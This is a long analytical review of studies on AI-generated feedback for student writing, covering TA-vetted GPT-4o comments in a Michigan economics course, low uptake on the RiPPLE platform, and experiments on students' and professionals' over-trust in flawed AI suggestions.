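To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the comments on faults that experts have confirmed. Experts could first list the surface and substantive faults in each student's draft. Researchers would then randomly assign each fault to receive no comment, a teacher's comment or an AI's comment. The teacher and AI comments would be unlabeled and matched for length. The faults without comments would show how often students fix faults unaided.

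If AI feedback is less effective only because of the topics it chooses, its comments should work as well as the teacher's when both address the same faults. If a gap remains, the researchers could test whether it disappears when the comments are equally specific.

A comment that supplies the solution both saves the student work and teaches something, so its effect can't show whether the obstacle was effort or knowledge. To separate the two, the researchers could give some students extra time and others a worked example from a different essay, which shows how to make such a change but leaves the student to do it. Extra time should lead to more substantive revisions if effort is the obstacle, but if students lack the knowledge, it should do little and the example should help. Graders who don't know which comments a student received would then judge whether each fault was gone, since a student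 who lacks the skill may make the change without fixing the fault.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one at Twente. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between uptake rates of 60% and 70%, researchers would need about 350 comments in each condition. In practice they would need more, because comments on the same student's essay are not independent. A student who ignores one comment is probably more likely to ignore the next.

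## An economics course where teaching assistants vetted the AI's comments

A person can catch vague or mistaken AI comments before the student sees them. Lu and colleagues tried this in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025, with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants (TAs) and 1,366 essays. Their program, FeedbackWriter, suggested comments that the TAs could adopt, edit or drop. For comparison, the TAs also wrote comments without AI. This was a harder test than in the trials by Meyer and colleagues and Chan and colleagues, where the comparison group received no feedback.

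### From a rubric item to a comment

The essays tested students' understanding of economics, and style hardly counted. In the first assignment, students wrote about a shift in demand from almond milk to oat milk and analysed either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on agricultural water. In the second, they found a news article about a market failure and proposed a remedy. The rubric had about 35 items per essay, such as explaining that consumers and producers would share the burden of the tax.

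FeedbackWriter used OpenAI's GPT-4o to work through the rubric one item at a time. The model found the sentences where the student had tried to address the item, then classified the item as met or missing. It drafted praise if the item was met, or a question that hinted at the gap without giving the answer if it was missing. For example, when a student had discussed only how the tax would affect consumers, the drafted comment included a question about who bears the burden and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market.

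The TA saw the relevant sentences highlighted, the verdict as a checkbox, and the AI's draft comment next to one that instructors had used in earlier semesters. Clicking the checkbox reversed the verdict and switched the draft comment between praise and criticism. The box for the final comment started empty, so nothing reached a student unless a TA put it there.

The team also had to rewrite the rubric for the model. TAs knew from the course what "a thorough welfare analysis" involved, but GPT-4o might count a mention of deadweight loss, the value lost when a market produces the wrong amount, as enough. The new rubric spelled out what students had to explain, and TAs in both conditions used it.

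### What the TAs kept and changed

The TAs left 6,121 comments on the essays they marked with AI help. About 51% started as AI suggestions and 22% as older instructor comments. The TAs edited roughly 18% of the suggestions they inserted, often to make them more specific. For example, one student had called two goods "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", and could easily have thought the point was already covered. The TA kept the AI's comment but added a question about what kind of substitutes they were.

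In two other studies, people who vetted AI feedback also left most of it unchanged. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied 117 teachers who could edit AI comments on short answers before sending them. They sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, supervising tutors approved without changes 74.4% of the 3,617 messages drafted by the AI model LearnLM. Many of their edits were small changes of style, such as removing an emoji.

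A high acceptance rate could mean that the AI's drafts were good or that the TAs barely checked them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Correcting the AI in FeedbackWriter took little effort, and the TAs told interviewers they made up their own minds before looking at its verdict. They reversed 11.3% of the verdicts.

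The TAs probably still missed some errors. An expert who marked a sample of 60 essays disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of rubric items. If that rate held throughout the course, the TAs left more than a quarter of the wrong verdicts uncorrected, even if every change they made was right. The TAs said that an overly strict verdict was easy to correct, while a fault the AI had overlooked was harder to notice.

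The trial can't show how much the vetting contributed, because no group received the AI's comments unchecked.

### Swapping conditions between assignments

Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the 11 TAs and their class sections to use FeedbackWriter or a similar program without AI for the first assignment, then swapped the conditions for the second. Each student therefore got AI-assisted feedback on one essay and human-only feedback on the other, so a strong section or a good TA could not benefit only one condition.

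The researchers assigned whole sections, although the paper's introduction describes the students as randomly assigned. About 32 students shared each TA, so if a TA did a better job on one assignment than on the other, a whole section's scores would move together. The statistical model allowed for TAs who were better or worse overall but not for variation in a TA's work between assignments, so its results are probably less certain than they look.

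An automated scorer gave each draft a score between 0 and 1, based on the rubric items it met:

| Feedback | First draft | Final draft | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Human-only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The final drafts were only 2 percentage points apart, but the AI-assisted essays had started 3 points lower. Fewer of them also came from the second assignment, where final scores were higher. After adjusting for such differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the benefit of AI assistance at 5 points, or roughly two more rubric items per essay.

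The paper reports this as d = 0.50 without explaining the calculation. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point benefit would normally give a d of about 0.3. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, rather than the 70th that the paper gives. A d of 0.50 would need a standard deviation of 10 points, which may be what remained after the model accounted for first drafts and for differences between students and TAs.

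Grading took the TAs about as long with the AI as without it. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, the team is now exploring whether AI help with routine tasks can free TAs for office hours and one-on-one support.

### Better revisions without better test scores

The day after the final draft was due, students could take a quiz on the same concepts for extra credit. The graders did not know which kind of feedback each student had received. Scores averaged 59% after AI-assisted feedback and 56% after human-only feedback, but the second quiz was much harder than the first and made up a larger share of the human-only quizzes. That difference alone explains a gap of about 3 points. In the adjusted comparison, the AI-assisted students scored 0.7 points lower, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.31).

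This comparison is flawed because it also adjusted for the quality of the final draft, so the estimate leaves out anything students learned by writing a better draft. But a draft that was 5 points better went with a quiz score less than half a point higher, so the adjustment can't have removed much. If the paper's margins of error are right, the true benefit is unlikely to be more than about one point on the quiz.

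Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gave students too little practice, since each concept came up only about once. This is plausible, and repeated use over a semester might have a different result. But the quiz results do not support Xu Wang's claim in Michigan Engineering's article that such tools "can help students learn more effectively". Wang is the study's corresponding author.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, warn against treating better work as evidence of learning, which they define as a lasting change that people can show without help. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) reports an experiment in which 117 university students revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a writing checklist, or with no help. Human scorers found that the ChatGPT group improved by about two points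 more than each of the other groups. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in what they had learned about the topic, or in how well they applied it to a new one. Some students had pasted ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays, which would raise their scores without teaching them much. However, each group had only 25 to 35 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in learning.

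AI help does sometimes improve test scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. The benefit lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), human tutors received AI suggestions while teaching, an arrangement close to FeedbackWriter's. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic in an intention-to-treat comparison. Tutoring may give students more chances to practise than a single round of written comments.

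### More comments in the same time

TAs with AI help wrote an average of 10.5 comments per first draft on the first assignment and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without it. Their feedback was also longer, at 286 words compared with 157. Students may have revised better because they had more feedback, regardless of whether a TA or the AI worded it.

The difference in useful advice was smaller than the difference in word count. AI-assisted feedback pointed out 13% more problems and offered 14% more solutions, according to an automated count. Some of the extra text summarised what the student had already written.

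Some of the improvement may have come from FeedbackWriter's interface rather than its AI. FeedbackWriter showed every rubric item beside the essay, with an older instructor comment one click away. In the version without AI, the rubric and the older comments were in a separate spreadsheet. One TA said that having every item on screen made it harder to miss any.

This hardly matters to a university choosing between the two programs, since more feedback in the same time is a benefit whatever its source, but it is important to anyone who wants to know whether AI-assisted comments are individually better. A trial could test that by giving both groups the same checklist and limiting the number of comments.

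Lu and colleagues also looked at whether students did better when their TA used more of the AI's suggestions. Each additional AI criticism that a TA adopted was associated with a final score half a point higher (p = 0.027). TAs adopted an average of nearly four per first draft, which would amount to about two points. AI praise and older instructor comments showed no such link. The evidence is weak because the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four kinds of comment.

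It is also only a correlation, because the TAs chose which suggestions to adopt. When an essay missed a whole concept, some TAs replaced several detailed comments with one broad one. Those students might well have improved less anyway, so low adoption could accompany weaker revisions even if the AI's comments had no effect. Randomly hiding some suggestions from the TAs would show whether adopting them makes a difference.

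### The AI as its own marker

The automated scorer used the same GPT-4o pipeline that had judged the rubric items for FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues chose it over the TAs' marks because the TAs varied a lot in how strictly they graded, and their marks on first drafts were provisional. The TAs had also graded the final drafts with AI help in one condition and without it in the other.

Models' bias towards their own writing could also matter here. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even with yes-or-no rubrics. When a text failed a rubric item, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the text was their own. Lu and colleagues give a good reply, which is that students wrote the essays and the AI's comments did not contain the expected solutions.

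It doesn't deal with the risk that AI comments steered students towards answers the scorer would accept even if an instructor would not. Suppose an AI comment prompts a student to explain how almond milk and oat milk are related, and the student adds that they are substitutes. Instructors wanted "substitutes in consumption", but the AI often accepted "substitutes" alone. The scorer would then give the student a point that an instructor would not.

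To check the scorer, Lu and colleagues had the expert judge all 35 rubric items in each of the 60 sampled essays. This took more than 13 hours and produced 2,100 judgements. The scorer agreed with 84.6% of them, GPT-5 with 85.8%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 85.7%. The scorer was therefore reasonably good at applying the rubric, but it was wrong on more than five items per essay on average, and the benefit of AI assistance was only about two items. These errors need not bias the comparison if they are equally common in both conditions, but an overall accuracy figure can't show whether they are.

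An invented example shows how much this could matter. In it, the final drafts in both conditions meet two-thirds of the rubric items, and the scorer wrongly marks 14.4% of those items as unmet. It also wrongly passes 10% of the unmet items in the human-only condition and 25% in the AI-assisted one. Its overall accuracy is then 84.6%, the same as in the expert check, but the AI-assisted essays appear 5 points better even though the two sets are equally good.

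*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar distortion in a study of how AI models respond to different prompts. The automatic scorer looked accurate overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. One apparent difference of 9.3 points shrank to 2.3 when a separate AI rater labelled the same responses.

Language models' scores can also understate an effect. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used eight language models to rescore essays from a trial of a literacy programme for young children. The programme's effect was 0.44 using human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The Michigan scorer may therefore have overstated or understated the benefit.

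The TAs agreed with 88.7% of the AI's verdicts, but this isn't conclusive because they could see each verdict when they made their decision. A better check would be to have experts mark final drafts from both conditions without knowing which condition each draft came from. They would need at least 180 drafts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. At the expert's pace of about 13 minutes an essay, the marking would take roughly 80 hours.

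## A learning platform where most students did not act on the feedback

Students in the Michigan course had to hand in a final draft, so they had a reason to read their comments. On RiPPLE, an online platform for university courses, students can submit their first draft unchanged, and most do. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of offering AI help on the platform, using records of 13,037 students and 51,296 pieces of work from 70 course offerings.

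Students on RiPPLE write study material for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, flashcards and worked examples. In each of four rounds, a student creates one of these resources, rates three by classmates and practises with ten more. Classmates' ratings cover accuracy, clarity, relevance to the topic and teaching value. RiPPLE combines them into a score from 0 to 5, which determines whether the resource joins the course's shared collection.

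### Fixed comments, an optional assistant and a staged process

In the first semester of 2025, students who requested AI comments on a draft received a fixed list of strengths and suggestions, and they could not ask questions about it. In the second semester, the platform replaced the list with an assistant that commented only when a student clicked an icon and asked for help. In the first semester of 2026, the platform brought back the list as part of a staged process. Students chose which suggestions to pursue and discussed them with the AI before revising, though they could skip these steps.

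| Workflow | AI model | What counted as uptake | Estimated uptake | Estimated quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comments | GPT-4o mini | An edit immediately after the comments | 14.1% | 4.191 |
| Optional assistant | GPT-4o mini | A request for help, followed by an edit at any later point | 0.1% | 4.244 |
| Staged process | GPT-5 mini | Any edit after the comments | 26.2% | 4.328 |

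The estimates take into account that most students made several resources. The unadjusted shares of resources that students edited are a little higher, at 18.8%, 0.2% and 28.9%. The platform's logs show that a student edited a resource, but not whether the edit was related to a suggestion, so a student who ignored every comment and corrected a typo would still count.

### A higher score with almost no use

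Resources from the semester with the optional assistant scored about 0.05 points higher than those from the semester with fixed comments. The assistant can't explain this difference, because students opened it for only 1% of drafts, or about 155 resources. Each of those resources would have had to gain about 5 points to raise the semester's average by 0.05, and the maximum score is 5.

Differences between the students are a more likely explanation. Each semester had different courses and students, who may have differed in ability or motivation. Students also rated each other's work, so a more generous group would have given itself higher scores. The fixed comments may even have made some resources slightly worse, though nothing in the data points to that. The difference is statistically significant because each group had around 14,000 rated resources, but this only makes chance an unlikely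 explanation.

The staged process has a larger lead over the fixed comments, at 0.137 points, but the same doubts apply. Its students also had a newer model, which may have written better comments, and another year's experience with AI. In addition, 23% of their resources have no quality score, compared with about 4% in each of the other groups. If the unscored resources had been scored and averaged about 3.8, the staged group's plain average would have been no higher than the fixed-comment group's 4.13. Because nobody rated the drafts, the study can't show how much quality improved from draft to final version in any of the workflows.

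The difference in uptake is also hard to interpret, because moving on to the next step and coming back later to edit would count as uptake in the staged process but not with fixed comments. The number of edits after feedback is less affected by this problem, and it was still higher in the staged process, at 0.87 per resource against 0.46 with fixed comments. So the stages may well have led students to edit more. To confirm this, researchers would need to assign the workflows at random within the same courses and use the same model in each.

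### Where students stopped

After students received the list of fixed comments, their next step in 78.6% of cases was self-assessment, in which they judge their own work before submitting it. Only about 19% went back to the editor.

Students did not use the optional assistant on 99% of drafts. They used it on roughly 155 and later edited 32 of those, or about one in five. That is close to the share for fixed comments, so the near-zero uptake seems to come from students not asking for help rather than ignoring the help they got.

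In the staged process, students picked at least one suggestion for 63% of resources but edited only 28.9% of them all. They therefore made no edits to more than half of the resources for which they had picked a suggestion. This may be because picking a suggestion takes only a click, while carrying it out can mean rewriting a question and all its answer choices. Some students may also have discussed a suggestion with the AI and decided against it.

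Some of this inaction may have been reasonable. Alsaiari and colleagues did not check which suggestions were sound, and students were right to ignore any that were flawed. Many of the drafts may also have been good enough already. With fixed comments, students submitted most resources without an immediate edit, and classmates still rated the resources 4.13 out of 5 on average.

Other studies also found low uptake. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analysed the work of 14,236 school pupils who received AI feedback on writing tasks set by their teachers. About half did not change a single character, and the share was similar across grades, types of task and features of the feedback. In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision* (2026), 433 university students received AI help with comments they were writing for classmates. Only 9% of the 7,670 instances of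 AI help led to a revision. Most of the AI's responses were positive and focused on strengths, so students may often have seen nothing to fix. They revised more often when the AI's response was less accurate, which is another reason not to treat a revision as proof of good feedback.

### Distrust of AI

RiPPLE's logs do not record why students did nothing, so evidence about the causes has to come from other studies. Students often cite distrust. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) summarises a survey of 6,960 Australian university students, half of whom had sought feedback from AI. The rest mainly gave doubts about its quality and trustworthiness as their reason for not doing so. *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?* (Glessmer, 2025) reports that even among those who used AI feedback, only about six in ten considered it trustworthy, compared with nine in ten for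 teachers' feedback. The survey ran from August to October 2024 (Open Forum, *How students use*, 2025), and students may trust newer models more.

But distrust may do more to stop students from seeking AI feedback than from acting on it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), 273 trainee teachers improved a badly written learning goal for a maths lesson. Each read one of 30 feedback messages written by experts, fellow students or ChatGPT, and guessed who had written it. Those who mistook ChatGPT's feedback for a fellow student's rated it 1.2 points more useful, on a 10-point scale, than those who recognised it as ChatGPT's.

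These beliefs did not predict whether the trainees followed the feedback. The trainees made 52% of the corrections called for in ChatGPT's messages, 45% of those in the experts' messages and 42% of those in fellow students' messages. Only the quality of the message, as coded by the researchers, significantly predicted uptake. This fits Yu's finding that an AI label did not make students revise less. However, Jacobsen and colleagues told the trainees to implement the suggestions rather than their own ideas, so a trainee who distrusted the feedback had little freedom to ignore it.

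People may work harder when they believe their feedback comes from a human. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 adults took a short coding course with AI-written feedback, and some were told it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this spent more time on the course than people who got equally slow feedback labelled as AI (d = 0.61). The evidence is fairly weak, because the result missed the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance. The comparison also leaves out the 46% who did not believe the story, and the believers may have differed from them in ways the study did not measure.

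### Effort, timing and knowing what to ask

Effort better explains why students with comments in front of them do nothing. In *Nonengagement and unsuccessful engagement with feedback in lower secondary education*, Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein (2025) gave automated feedback to 937 German pupils and asked them to revise. A fifth changed nothing, and pupils who found the task worthwhile in itself were more likely to revise successfully. Another 47% revised without improving, which was linked to cognitive ability and English grades. Some students may therefore avoid revising because they expect it to fail.

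If effort is the obstacle, rewards should help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* reports that 13 of 25 instructors in the 2026 trial described use of their AI tools as uneven or dependent on the context. One had first made the tools voluntary and found that students ignored them unless using them earned bonus points or was part of a class requirement. This is one teacher's experience, but a trial could easily test the effect of rewards by offering credit to a random half of a class.

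The timing of feedback could matter. RiPPLE's fixed comments arrived when students had a complete draft and could go straight on to self-assessment, and students might be more willing to change a half-finished question. But faster feedback is not necessarily better. Morris and Maes found that people wrote more complex code when AI feedback took 60 seconds to arrive than when it took five, although they spent no more time on the task overall.

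Help can also appear without a request. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, describes two studies by Philip Oreopoulos of the University of Toronto and colleagues in a Tennessee school district. In one, middle-school students could ask for help from Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy. They used it on only about a third of the days they worked on the site, and many sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answers. In the other study, a chatbot popped up while students were solving maths problems. A week later, working without AI, those students were slightly more likely to answer similar problems correctly than a control group that had no chatbot. Because of that comparison, the study does not show that unrequested help works better than help students have to ask for.

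An assistant that waits for questions also relies on students to notice a problem and put it into words. WSB-TV quoted Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, as saying that "students aren't great at asking questions well". Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, and that the organisation is redesigning the tutor to offer help without waiting for the perfect question.

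RiPPLE's assistant suggested questions only after students opened it, and most never did, so they can't have been put off by an empty text box. They may have seen no need for help, expected little from it, or not realised that it could comment on their draft. In the Australian survey, many students who had not sought AI feedback did not know it was an option, even though they used AI for other things.

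Students ask for help more often when they don't need to think of a question. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied college students training as tutors, who could request AI feedback on a specific written answer. The paper's table of results implies that they received feedback in about a third of the lessons that offered it, but the text says a third is the share that went without it. Either figure is far above RiPPLE's 1%, although the students and their task were different. Students who tended to request more feedback also scored higher on the final test, so voluntary help may mostly reach people who need it less.

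These studies suggest that RiPPLE's optional assistant failed mainly because students saw no reason to open it, and that effort probably explains much of why students did not act on comments that were already on screen. Distrust could contribute to both problems, but there is only weak evidence that it stops people from acting on feedback they have already read.

### Thirteen essays in one semester

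Attitudes can also change as students gain experience with AI feedback. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, followed 283 first-year humanities students at an Estonian university in autumn 2025. For each of 13 assignments, the students wrote a short essay reflecting on a lecture, pasted it into a chatbot of their choice with a prompt from the course, and said in a sentence or two whether the feedback was useful.

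A language model sorted the 2,988 appraisals and classed 57% as helpful, 34% as mixed and 9% as unhelpful. The share that mainly described the feedback as giving usable suggestions or a clear next step fell from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last. The share that mainly complained that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth assignment.

The decline came even though the course told the chatbots to be more concrete after the fourth assignment. The share of feedback rated as highly specific to the essay rose from 2% to 11% after that change. Students may have become better at spotting weak advice, or tired of receiving the same kind of comment every week. Karjus and colleagues could not separate these explanations or tell whether individual students had become better judges.

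Many students may also have stopped writing the essays themselves. An AI-text detector classified 8.5% of essays as likely AI-generated on the first assignment and 40.3% on the last. The detector does not officially support Estonian, but it made no errors in a small test of 25 human-written and 25 generated texts. A student who did not write the essay has little reason to care about advice on improving it, and may have had a chatbot write the appraisal too.

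Students who called the feedback helpful did not reflect more deeply in their essays the following week. The course did not require them to revise the essay they had received feedback on, and they could get full marks without reflecting more deeply.

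## An experiment with deliberately flawed suggestions

To learn how well people tell good advice from bad, researchers need to know in advance which is which, and on RiPPLE nobody did. In *Think Before You Accept*, Yan Tao, Jennifer Meyer and René Kizilcec had an AI model write four sound and four flawed suggestions for each student's draft. Students who only had to choose accepted most of the flawed suggestions, while those who also had to write a reason for each choice accepted fewer than half.

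### Eight suggestions for each draft

The experiment took place in a data science course for advanced students at a US university. Each student took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how educational data could test that position, in a short proposal written in 20 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each proposal, a sound one and a flawed one on each of four topics.

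Suppose a student wants to test whether people learn more if they try a problem before the teacher explains it. The examples below are invented, but they match the flaws in the experiment:

| Topic | Flaw | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | An invented or misapplied theory with false references | Cite "delayed clarity theory" and a journal article that does not exist |
| Data | An irrelevant data source | Add national figures on school bus use |
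| Analysis | An invalid inference | Say that equal test scores in both groups would prove that trying first works better |
| Writing | A structure wrong for a proposal | Move the hypothesis to the end, after several paragraphs of background |

Tao checked the suggestions for 19 of the students. All 76 suggestions meant to be flawed had the intended flaw. Five of the 76 meant to be sound also had a problem, such as overstating a theory, so a student who rejected a "sound" suggestion was occasionally right.

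Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with sound and flawed ones mixed together and a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Another also wrote a brief reason for each decision. The third could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much like answering the single question at the end of a chatbot's list of edits.

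The model then rewrote the draft to include the suggestions the student had accepted. Accepting a suggestion therefore took one click, while students on RiPPLE had to make the change themselves. This difference probably explains much of why acceptance was so much higher than uptake on RiPPLE.

### Choosing with and without a reason

| Group | Students | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
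|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | 65 | 65% | 81% | 20 (31%) |
| Separate choices with reasons | 64 | 41% | 86% | 10 (16%) |
| Accept all, none or some | 62 | No usable data | No usable data | 20 (32%) |

Having to give reasons reduced over-trust by 24 percentage points without increasing under-use. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, and the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could easily be due to chance. Students who gave reasons had a lower uptake rate overall, even though they chose better.

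Part of the improvement came from a fall in the share of students who accepted all eight suggestions, from 31% without reasons to 16% with them, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). The published rates imply that the other students also accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions when given reasons, about 30% compared with 49%.

Judging suggestions one at a time made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything, though Tao and colleagues had expected it to make students more selective than an accept-all option. The margin of error for this comparison is about 16 points, so separate choices may have helped somewhat. A technical error also stopped students in the third group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been better or worse at avoiding the flawed ones.

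Still, the result is a reason to doubt that small obstacles are enough to prevent overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends measures such as an extra click or a disclaimer, which can slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI. Almost a third of Tao's students accepted everything, even though they had to make eight separate decisions and had a disclaimer on the screen. All three groups saw the disclaimer, so the experiment could not measure its effect. It may have helped a little, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

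### Reasons, time and responsibility

Writing reasons also took longer. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median decision time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. The extra time may explain why giving reasons helped. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were flawed.

Tao and colleagues argue that a hint can't be the whole explanation, because students who gave reasons accepted just as many sound suggestions as the others. This is a good argument against the idea that a hint made students suspicious of every suggestion, but a hint could also make them read more carefully, which would help them reject the flawed suggestions and keep the sound ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose adding a group that spends the same amount of time on writing that doesn't involve evaluating the suggestions.

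People may also take more care when they are accountable for a decision. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, summarises flight simulator experiments in which participants were less likely to follow automation blindly when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Warning them about the problem and encouraging them to verify the system's output also helped, but crews did no better than individuals. Tao's students had little accountability because the activity was anonymous and ungraded, so the effect of giving reasons might be larger on graded work.

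Half of the suggestions were flawed by design, far more than current models normally produce, so the acceptance rates do not measure how often students follow bad advice in ordinary use. The high share of flawed suggestions gave the researchers enough bad decisions to study in a single class. With fewer flawed suggestions, students would have fewer chances to accept one, but they might also become less alert.

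The value of asking for reasons also depends on how common flaws are. In this experiment, asking prevented about one flawed change per student and took selective students about three extra minutes. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed, the same three minutes would prevent far fewer mistakes, and students might soon start writing any reason just to reach the next screen.

### Good decisions for bad reasons

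Some of Tao's students were already doing that. The 64 students who had to explain themselves wrote 256 reasons for their decisions on flawed suggestions, and at least some of them gave "Not really necessary" as the reason for every rejection. They may have considered each suggestion carefully, or they may have wanted to finish quickly.

The task required students to write a reason, and those who accepted flawed suggestions most often gave vague approval, such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, for example that more evidence or more data always makes a proposal stronger. Seven students justified the unsuitable structure by repeating the AI's claim that it would improve the flow or readability.

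More surprisingly, 24 students rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked why they should propose evidence against the side they were arguing for. The student was right to reject this suggestion, but a good proposal deals with opposing evidence, so the same reasoning could lead them to reject sound advice another time.

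Only 14 of the 64 students mentioned that the theory or its references might be false. Some had tried to verify the source and found nothing. Others knew enough about research on learning to see that the claim was wrong, and a few were unsure and wanted to check before accepting it. More students might have had doubts they didn't write down, but the fall in acceptance probably overstates how many recognised the flaw.

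Students did better with the invalid inference. Twenty-two pointed out the faulty logic, which was by far the most common reason for rejecting that suggestion. A careful reader can find a logical error by thinking through the suggestion, but has to search for an invented reference, or already know the field, to tell it from a real one.

### Automation bias and domain knowledge

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as Tao's students did when they accepted the invented theory. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a code reviewer overlooks a bug that an automated review did not list.

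Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

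| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. But even very experienced radiologists got most of those cases wrong. As in Tao's experiment, the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

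*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output. It also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to check, which fits the difference between the invented theory and the invalid inference. These findings suggest that people are most likely to follow bad advice on subjects they know little about, where they also have the most reason to ask for help.

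Asking for reasons makes people use what they know, but it doesn't teach them anything about the subject. Tao and colleagues warn that it may therefore help well-prepared students most and widen the gap between them and the rest. The researchers couldn't test this because they hadn't measured what each student knew beforehand.

More specific questions might help students who know less. Tao and colleagues suggest prompts that make students decide what to check in a suggestion, how to judge it and what proof they would need before accepting it. For example, a student who decided to check the references, and then looked them up, could have caught the invented theory without knowing any learning research.

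Having the AI explain itself is a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The AI's reasoning similarly misled the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. Reasoning seems to help people more when they have to do it themselves.

### Following corrections that are wrong

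Writers were following wrong corrections before language models became common. Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, observed six Mandarin-speaking university students using Grammarly on essays from their own courses. The students treated its comments as proofreading rather than a chance to learn, perhaps because most comments came with a ready-made correction. Their trust in Grammarly influenced how they responded to its comments more than their level of English did.

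Six students are too few to estimate how often people accept a wrong correction. Liu and Yu (2022), in *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback*, report figures for 24 students of English at a Chinese university. The students revised essays with Write & Improve, a free program from Cambridge that can supply a correction, flag a word without correcting it, or shade a sentence that seems weak. Two raters judged whether each comment was accurate, and Liu and Yu counted any revision based on a comment as uptake.

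| Type of comment | Comments that were accurate | Uptake of accurate comments | Uptake of inaccurate comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested correction | 83% | 94% | 81% |
| Flagged word | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Shaded sentence | 94% | 72% | 69% |

Students acted on most of the inaccurate comments. None of the differences in uptake was statistically significant, but there were only 100 inaccurate comments, so the students may have been somewhat better at telling them apart than the test could detect.

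One mistaken comment flagged the phrase "according to", which both raters considered acceptable. Students told Liu and Yu that they had doubted the comment because their teachers had never objected to the phrase. All but two changed it anyway, either altering its spelling or replacing it with something like "based on". The raters judged all these changes unsuccessful.

An average of about 40% of students' revisions improved the text after an inaccurate suggested correction, compared with 89% after an accurate one. Both the 40% and the difference are very rough estimates because there were only 25 inaccurate corrections.

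### Errors in the finished text

Tao and colleagues did not grade the revised proposals, so their experiment doesn't show how much damage the flawed suggestions did. A false reference could ruin a proposal, while a hypothesis stated late might only annoy the reader. A few studies have looked for errors in finished work, but their participants received suggested text or whole drafts instead of critiques.

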